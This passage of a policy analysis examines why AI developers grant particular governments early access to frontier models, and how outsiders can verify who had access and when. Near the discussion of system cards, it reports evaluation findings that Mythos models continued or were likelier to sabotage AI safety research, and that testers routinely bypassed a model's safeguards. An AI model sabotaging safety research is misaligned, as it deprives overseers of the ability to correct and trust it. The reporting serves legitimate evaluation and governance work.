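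When OpenAI promised in 2024 to share future models with the American institute, Schwartz warned in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI* that the company's lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the institute's purpose.

OpenAI does not seem to want to avoid all regulation, though. By July 2026 Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, was praising the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard, but he still wanted federal experts to do the testing. OpenAI seems rather to prefer one set of rules and one tester, which would suit a large company well even if the rules were fairly strict.

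American developers may also benefit from helping CAISI because it looks for faults in their Chinese competitors' models, though developers mention this less often. OpenAI's submission asked the federal body to examine foreign models for back doors and "malign influence", and CAISI has since published critical reports on DeepSeek.

A developer seeking goodwill would be expected to give early access first to governments whose rules are still open to influence. This fits Britain in 2023 and the United States throughout. It also fits OpenAI's offer of a cyber model to the European Commission in May 2026, three months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The EU had already passed its law but had not yet decided how strictly to apply it to any company.

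### Government contracts

The same submission asked for "glide paths" to government contracts, including national-security work, for companies that shared their models. It also asked the government to give developers classified intelligence about threats. RUSI argues that early-access status can protect a company against competitors and help it sell to the government.

If developers favour governments that buy more from them, the biggest customers should get access first. That would put the United States well ahead, but developers would have little reason to serve Britain before other medium-sized customers. Fortune (2025) reported that the British government signed a major deal with Anthropic in February 2025. Anthropic had been giving AISI models since June 2024, so the deal cannot explain how the access began, although the access may have helped Anthropic win the deal.

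The Defense Department effectively blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026, yet the company let American officials test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's June launch. A company that shared models only to win contracts would have had less reason to keep sharing them. However, two months after the blacklisting, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models anyway, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, so Anthropic could have been cooperating to win the business back.

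### Pressure from the home government

Companies rarely say publicly that they share models out of fear. In its security statement for OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI presents closeness to Washington as a matter of principle, writing that it "best advances democratic AI". But in May 2026, people at leading AI companies told Axios anonymously that the companies were cooperating with the White House's plans partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

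RUSI takes the defensive reason more seriously, arguing that a company the government has just named a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse a voluntary request. The June directive showed every other developer that officials could restrict a model days after launch.

If American developers choose which governments to serve first out of fear of their own, they would serve the United States first and make other governments wait whenever Washington objects. The best evidence for this is that AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. AISI had the same expertise as in August and still could not fine anyone, but the White House had asked developers to finish American tests first. British officials saw Anthropic's decision as falling into line with the Trump administration, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TNW.

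The same explanation does not fit the early years. TIME reported in January 2025, citing three people, that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release. Google DeepMind did not announce an agreement with CAISI until almost 16 months after that article. Anthropic gave AISI the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, two months before signing with the American institute. Google may have shared models informally with US officials, but on the public record, Britain got access before the developers' home government did.

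### Testers with no power to punish

One difference between AISI and the EU's AI Office, according to *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025), from the University of Oxford, is that AISI handles companies' proprietary information while the AI Office is a regulator. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, considers AISI's lack of power to impose decisions a weakness, but a developer would probably find it attractive. Her fellowship is funded by Google, one of the companies that AISI tests.

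This explanation predicts that AISI and, within the EU, ENISA will get models before the AI Office. Anthropic's behaviour with Mythos matches both predictions, but OpenAI's behaviour does not, because it included the AI Office among the European bodies that could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Quartz (2026).

But that offer exposed OpenAI less than a full test would have. The company was already offering the model in a limited preview to vetted cybersecurity teams, and businesses and national authorities could also apply. The AI Office was joining a group of users rather than getting an unfinished model with the safeguards off. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* also points out that the Commission still depended on a company volunteering.

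The American case fits even less well. CAISI cannot fine a developer, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June. Anthropic responded by promising US agencies more early access. A developer may avoid a foreign regulator and still open its models to a home government with much stronger powers, because refusing that government is riskier.

### Staff time and delay

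Each tester needs attention from the few people who know the model well. OpenAI built custom versions of its systems for AISI's biology tests, then adjusted them in response to the results. Lehane complains that overlapping state rules also take resources away from safety, especially at small companies.

The largest developers could hire more people, but this would not fully solve the problem, because new engineers need time to learn the safeguards and may not be ready before launch.

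A developer also has to consider the precedent it sets. In 2023 British officials asked AI companies for their models' weights. The companies refused, partly because giving weights to one government would make it harder to refuse others, whether democratic or not. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface.

The work involved in giving each government access helps explain why developers would keep the list short and favour governments already on it, since they have already built the connections and know the people. It does not explain which governments get on the list first. Reducing that work would make it easier to add more governments. In an older policy paper on outside testing, Anthropic proposed practice runs and a very fast, automated first stage of testing. A government that could run such a test in a day, on tools the developer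 already supported, would be much easier to include than one that needed weekly meetings.

### How the explanations fare

| Explanation | Who should come first | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong testers with secret data | Fits | Fits testing since 2024, but not the 2023 promise or the September hold | Fits, since the AI Office had few testers |
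| Goodwill | Governments still settling their rules | Fits | Fits | Fits OpenAI's offer better than Anthropic's delay |
| Contracts | The largest customers | Fits | Weak | Weak |
| Home-government pressure | The United States | Fits 2026, but not the early years | Fits the September hold | Explains part of ENISA's delay |
| No power to punish | Advisory bodies | Weak | Fits | Fits Anthropic, but not OpenAI |
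| Staff time | Existing partners | Fits | Fits until September | Fits |

The US case is the least informative, since nearly every explanation predicts that the United States will come first. The effects of contracts and government pressure cannot be separated, because the US government is both a very large customer and the only government that can easily stop an American company from releasing a model. A developer that shared its models with the US government despite having no hope of federal business would provide a cleaner test.

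In Europe, it is equally hard to tell whether developers favour an agency for its expertise or for its lack of regulatory power. In April 2026, AISI had skilled testers and no power to fine anyone, while the AI Office was short of testers and about to gain that power. The same problem arises in the United States. Lehane prefers federal testers because they have more expertise than state testers and have access to classified systems, but the states are also the ones passing laws with penalties.

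Two possible changes would help show whether developers favour governments for their expertise or for their lack of regulatory power. The EU plans to have its own capacity to evaluate models in 2027. If developers still avoid the AI Office once it has good testers, its regulatory power will be the more likely reason. If Britain gave AISI legal powers and developers became less open with the same team, that would show that expertise mattered less than they claim.

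For now, different motives seem to have mattered at different times. Britain probably won a promise of early access in 2023 through goodwill, and AISI's skill gave the companies a reason to keep it. By September 2026, pressure from Washington could override both.

### Chinese developers and their government

Chinese companies show their models to their own government first, largely because the law requires it. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms.

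In practice, companies register their models before launch with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Each company submits its assessment, blocked keywords and test questions, and officials can try the model themselves. A 2024 technical standard recommends at least 2,000 test questions and 10,000 keywords. Under Article 19, companies must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request.

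Chinese officials therefore have a right to early access, unlike American officials. But much of the review concerns political and other forbidden content. A model could pass it without anyone measuring how well it can hack, so registration does not replace the kind of test that CAISI or AISI runs.

The Measures exempt companies from this duty if they develop a model without offering it to the mainland public. A developer could therefore probably publish a model's weights for foreigners to download before registering a Chinese service that uses it. The Chinese government might then get access to the model no earlier than anyone else.

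Chinese developers would show a preference for their own government, rather than just obedience, if they shared models when the law did not require it. There is little public evidence of this. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the November 2026 governance report by Qiao and colleagues, alongside people from Chinese testing bodies such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The companies and the testers evidently know each other, but they could work on a report together without sharing a model.

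OpenAI's 2025 submission went much further and called DeepSeek "state-controlled". OpenAI was then asking the US government for help against Chinese competition, and it argued specifically that Chinese law can force DeepSeek to hand over user data. That is a serious concern for DeepSeek's customers, but it has little to do with who sees an unreleased model.

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given a foreign government a model before release. CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after it became available for anyone to download.

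### European developers and their governments

Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known developer, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it has to report to the AI Office on its most advanced models. Its main duty is therefore to the EU rather than the French government.

Mistral has close ties to the French state. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use the company's models, software and services. The agreement is for operational use, and there is no public sign that the ministry gets models before other customers. France also set up a national institute for evaluating AI in 2025, but neither the institute nor Mistral has announced a test of an unreleased model. Mistral is not known to have given early access to a foreign state either.

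The silence is weak evidence against home-government bias. Mistral's models are less capable than the best American ones, so officials have had less reason to ask for early access. The company also publishes many of them as open weights, which any government can test on release day.

Google DeepMind, based in London but American-owned, complicates the idea of a home government. Its early cooperation with AISI could reflect its location, but Anthropic and OpenAI had no such tie to Britain and cooperated too. A British frontier developer would better test whether developers favour their home government. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design a "fully sovereign" British model. The British government would very probably see it first because defence contractors would be designing it, so the more interesting question would be whether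 CAISI also got it before release.

The evidence that developers favour their home governments comes mostly from American companies, and even they showed no clear bias before 2026. The bias could grow stronger if governments became part-owners of developers, because they would no longer need to ask for access as outsiders. RUSI notes that Trump and other officials have favoured taking government stakes in AI companies, as the US did with the chipmaker Intel.

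### Research on what developers do

Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 examine how developers choose governments, and no published survey appears to have asked the staff who make these decisions. The best evidence on motives comes from journalists' interviews. TIME's account of AISI cites two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the Downing Street meeting and three with direct knowledge of the Gemini Ultra test. Axios relied on unnamed company sources who had an interest in looking cooperative. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talent, but his is an insider's view of AISI and is weaker evidence about the companies.

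Larger studies have looked at governments instead. Qiao and colleagues used public information to score the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators. Their scores could help a developer judge whether a government is ready for a model, but they cannot show whether any developer chose its partners for their readiness.

The companies' own documents are more plentiful than other evidence but less reliable. OpenAI wrote its 2025 submission to persuade the White House, so it is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted from the government, but not of why it shares models with anyone else. A study that interviewed company negotiators about governments they turned down would reveal more about the companies' priorities than a list of successful partnerships.

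### When testers and companies need each other

A testing institute needs models to do its work, which gives developers influence over it. British officials learned this in 2023, when their request for model weights strained relations with the companies. According to TIME, officials concluded that it was far more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to antagonise them and risk AISI's access. Ministers also wanted the companies to invest in Britain.

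The obvious danger is that testers will soften their findings. There is no public case of AISI or CAISI doing so, and both have published results unfavourable to developers. For example, they reported that they could routinely bypass Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, and AISI kept getting models afterwards. But TIME found that AISI often withholds its results and does not disclose whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether AISI had softened its unpublished findings.

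Developers also control much of the publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the two institutes on 12 September 2025, and the AI Security Institute welcomed them the same day. The flaws and fixes they describe are real, but a company is unlikely to publicise a flaw it failed to fix. Some details also become exaggerated when others repeat them. OpenAI said AISI had submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led to various improvements. CEPA described these as more than a dozen flaws that would have let users develop biological weapons, all fixed before GPT-5's release.

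Testers can also negotiate the terms of access. AISI worried that developers might watch its tests and adjust their models to pass. TIME reports that, as a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. This protected the independence of the results but made it harder to trace a leak or a stolen account.

Companies may give in to a government to protect their sales. For example, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Anthropic, however, refused the Pentagon's terms and accepted the loss of business. RUSI worries most about companies that negotiate alone, because officials can press each one separately to change what it offers. It suggests that published, shared standards would make refusing politically easier.

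Staff also move between AI developers and governments. AISI hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which CEPA believes helped the companies trust it, and Bradley has since left to found an AI start-up in San Francisco. These moves spread skills that governments badly need, but a tester may be writing about a former or future employer. An institute should therefore ask staff to declare these interests before it assigns them to a test.

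A government can limit the pressure by agreeing with the developer, before testing starts, on which results it will publish and when. The developer would then have to object to publication before it knew whether the results were embarrassing. The officials who negotiate access should not edit the findings, and those who buy AI for the government should have no say in the access negotiations or the findings. A small institute without enough staff to separate these jobs could ask a second institute to review its conclusions before the developer sees them, if the confidentiality terms allow it.

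## Checking which governments had access, and when

Outsiders can often establish that a government had early access to a model, but rarely the day that access began. The evidence is spread across test reports, system cards, agreements, official statements and newspapers, which prove different things.

### What each kind of evidence proves

The table ranks the evidence by how well it answers one question: did this government use this model?

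| Rank | Evidence | What it proves | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A government's own test report | The government used the model and got results | When access began, and which findings the government withheld |
| 2 | A developer's system card that names the government | By the developer's account, the government tested the model | Findings the developer left out |
| 3 | An official's public statement about a named model | The government acknowledges that it had the model, or lacked it | The version, the dates and the kind of access |
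| 4 | An anonymous press report | Someone told a journalist that it happened | Whether the person was right, and why they spoke |
| 5 | An agreement | Both sides expected to share models | Whether any test took place |

An agreement ranks last as evidence of access because it concerns future access. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for example, do not prove that it tested any particular model from those companies. An agreement would, however, be the best evidence of what a developer promised.

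An official's statement is most useful when it is about a specific model. In July 2026, a British minister gave a general assurance that the country saw models well before deployment, but this was not true of Mythos 5.1 that September.

Several news stories can also rest on a single source. ITPro and eWeek both reported that Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but they were relaying the Financial Times, so they count as one anonymously sourced report. The claim became much stronger when AISI's director publicly acknowledged the lack of access, as Stan reported.

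### Nine models compared

The table covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the table can't show how often any government gets access.

| Model | Release | Governments and kind of access | Timing | Findings published | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | 22 October 2024 | US and UK: joint testing | Before release; days not stated | Yes, 28 days after release | Government report |
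| o1 (OpenAI) | 5 December 2024 | US and UK: joint testing | Before release; days not stated | Yes, 13 days after release | Government report |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | UK: testing of biological safeguards | Work began at least 68 days before release | Company summary, 36 days after release | Developer's account |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 18 November 2025 | UK: access, details not stated | Not stated | None known | An MP's question in Parliament |
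| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Announced 7 April 2026; no general release | UK: testing. The system card mentions unnamed "government organizations" | Not stated | Yes, by AISI in April | Government report |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | US and UK: testing | Weeks before release | UK findings, in the system card | System card for the UK; company statement for the US |
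| | | EU: Mythos 5 for ENISA | Up to 93 days after release to partners | None known | Official statement |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Around the start of September 2026 | UK: testing | Before release; days not stated | None known | Official statement |
| | | EU: access for ENISA | By 10 September | None known | Official statement |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | US: reportedly received by testing bodies. UK: no access before release | Not stated | None known | Press report for the US; official statement for the UK |
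| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November 2026 | Not established | Not established | None known | None |

None of the rows has the date on which a government first got the model. The GPT-5 row comes closest, because AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, at least 68 days before the launch. But AISI was working with prototype safeguards, so it may have received the finished model much later.

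The card for Mythos Preview allows a rougher estimate. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the announcement. Outside testers probably got the model later than the staff did, which would have given them less than six weeks with it before the announcement.

The United States has usually received access first, but only the two rows from 2024 are supported by a US agency's own test report. British access is easier to document, so counting published reports would make Britain look more favoured than it is.

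### How long ENISA waited for Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) covered the launch of its public version, Fable 5, the same day. On 10 September, 93 days later, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5.

The Commission's spokesman, as quoted by The New Indian Express, did not say which day access began, so the wait could have been at most 93 days. The US ban on foreign users ran until 30 June, which makes access before then very unlikely, so the shortest plausible wait was about three weeks. The true figure is probably much closer to 93 days, because the Commission had been under pressure to get the model and had little reason to keep quiet once it had access.

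The starting date is a choice, and it changes the result considerably:

| Count from | Days to 10 September |
|---|---|
| 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 156 |
| About 31 May: Anthropic offers ENISA access | About 102 |
| 9 June: selected partners get Mythos 5 | 93 |
| 26 June: the US lets approved American organisations have it back | 76 |
| 30 June: the US lifts the rest of its ban | 72 |

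BDM counted five months of negotiations, which roughly matches the first row, while Euronews counted three months from the release to partners. Neither count is wrong, but a reader comparing the headlines might think one is.

The June suspension also made the partners' head start shorter than 93 days. They had Mythos 5 for three days before Anthropic shut it off, and approved American organisations could use it again only from 26 June. An approved American partner could therefore have used the model for at most 79 of the 93 days.

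However, at least two partners, the security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept Mythos Preview during the suspension, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview in hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For a defender, the important date was probably when the first Mythos model arrived, so 156 days is a better measure of Europe's disadvantage than 93.

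The gap between Britain and the EU is even harder to calculate, because neither AISI nor ENISA has published the date needed. It was probably longer than 93 days, since AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before 9 June.

### What system cards leave out

Anthropic's cards for three successive Mythos models show how much disclosure can vary within one company.

Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that it had given the model to external groups, "including government organizations", but it did not name the governments or give dates. It did name several private testers, such as METR and Epoch AI, so it had no general rule against identifying outsiders.

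Readers cannot reliably identify the governments from the results. The card describes an unnamed tester's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert over 10 hours. AISI's report describes a similar simulation, which may or may not be the same test, and estimates 20 hours. Some of the passages on outside testing use the British spellings "behaviour" and "defences" in a document that otherwise uses American spelling, which hints at a British author. But spelling is a poor basis for a public record, and Anthropic changed its next Mythos card to American spelling two days after publishing it.

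That next card, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is much clearer. AISI appears in four section headings, covering hacking ability, resistance to attacks on the safeguards, alignment, and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. No heading names an American agency, but Anthropic said elsewhere that the US government had helped test the safeguards, so the headings alone don't show every government that took part.

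Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 no longer mentions AISI in its headings. This is consistent with the reports that AISI had no access, but Anthropic does not explain the change in the external testing section. Comparing a card with its predecessor helps reveal missing names, which are easy to overlook in a document of more than 200 pages.

The same card shows that more detail is possible. Anthropic reported that one contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent over 6,500 requests. Another, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts. A company that can publish this about its contractors could usually do the same for a government institute that agreed.

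Cards also often omit which version each tester received. Anthropic wrote that outside evaluators test different iterations of a model, some with harmlessness training and some without, but its general description doesn't specify which evaluators received which version. A government's results can differ substantially depending on the version it tests. In one test of Mythos Preview, the model received a record in which it had already begun to undermine AI safety research. An earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%.

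A system card is the developer's account, even when it names a government. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, cites AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. Anthropic published the result, but Simula's researchers objected that it appeared under a reassuring headline. They also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's best scores, and saw similar limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google. A government that wants the public to know its findings should publish its own summary, as AISI did for Mythos Preview.

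Refusals are the hardest facts to find, because a developer has no reason to list the governments it turned down, and those governments may not want to publicize it. Brazil's unsuccessful requests became public because its officials talked to a newspaper. If a government was refused and said nothing, outsiders could not tell that it had asked.

### What the law requires developers to publish

None of the three main disclosure regimes requires a developer to publish a list of the governments that saw a model, with dates.

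California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring developers to disclose which governments had access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that the law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing risks, including those from internal use. With each new frontier model, these developers must also publish a report that includes the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. But the law does not require names, dates or versions, so a phrase such as "government organizations" would probably satisfy it. Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

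New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and requires developers to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A framework can describe how a company plans to use outside testers, but would not normally record who tested a particular model.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office may therefore know who tested a model when the public does not.

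The Mythos 5.1 card tested these rules in practice, because SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic published it. The company described its outside testing as part of the framework it uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. AISI's absence still went unexplained, and the public learned of it from a newspaper.

A developer could bind itself more tightly without any new law. Under SB 53, it faces fines of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised in its framework to name each government tester and the dates of access, California might be able to enforce the promise. Current frameworks fall far short of this. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against established risk management practice, and the median score was 18%. Phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate"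 weakened many important commitments.

### Shared criteria and a public register

RUSI proposes that governments, developers and independent testers first agree on a shared vocabulary. It argues that "trusted partner" and "preview access" are political labels used in place of technical ones. Two governments could both be called trusted partners even if one uses an ordinary version of a model for a week and the other uses a version with reduced safeguards for months.

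RUSI would then judge each arrangement by established security principles. Testers should get only the access their task requires, for a limited time, and only people who need the model should use it. Under these principles, the US government's 30-day window should match the time a hacking review needs. Officials have not said publicly whether it does, or whether a month is simply what the companies would accept. RUSI also wants published criteria for what triggers a government review and what a partner must do to earn trusted status.

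A public register is the simplest way to show which governments actually got a model, since published criteria would only let a government see why it had to wait. Each entry would need to list the model, the government body, the kind of access, the version, the dates access opened and closed, and a link to any findings. For an imaginary model released on 1 March 2027, an entry might record that from 3 to 17 February AISI had hosted access to a near-final version with reduced safeguards. A reader could work out that AISI started 26 days before launch and had the model for two weeks.

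Both the developer and the government should confirm each entry in the register, so that neither can exaggerate its cooperation. RUSI lists several bodies that could work on shared standards, including the Frontier Model Forum and the international network of testing institutes, but none yet has responsibility for government access. The network would be a better host for the register than the Forum, because the Forum represents the companies whose choices would be made public.

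Security officials could reasonably object that such a register would reveal unreleased models and help spies choose which institute to attack. Publishing entries only after a model's release, and after the government's access has ended, would remove most of this risk. AISI and CAISI are already obvious targets, so a competent intelligence service would learn very little from confirmation that one of them tested a model last month. For a model that never goes on general sale, like Mythos Preview, the date of the developer's public announcement could replace the release date.

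Classified tests need different treatment because the subject of a test, or a particular agency's involvement, may be sensitive. The register could record only that a classified test took place and which government ran it, leaving out the agency, the tasks and the results. If even that were too sensitive, officials could publish an annual total of classified tests. This would be much less useful for checking which government had access first, but it would show how many tests were missing from the register.

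The objection is strongest for refusals, because a list of countries without a model that finds software flaws could help attackers choose targets. The register should leave out the names of refused governments unless they ask to be included. Developers could instead publish how many governments asked for access, how many got it, and the most common reasons for refusal. Brazil could then see whether its experience was unusual without revealing any weakness it had not already made public.

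RUSI accepts that standards bodies work more slowly than governments impose restrictions, so it proposes agreeing on minimum disclosure now and leaving formal standards for later. Developers could begin by putting the main facts of a register entry in their system cards, with each government body's consent. Britain's policy of refusing a "running commentary" on tests need not prevent this, since each model would have only a single entry, published after launch.
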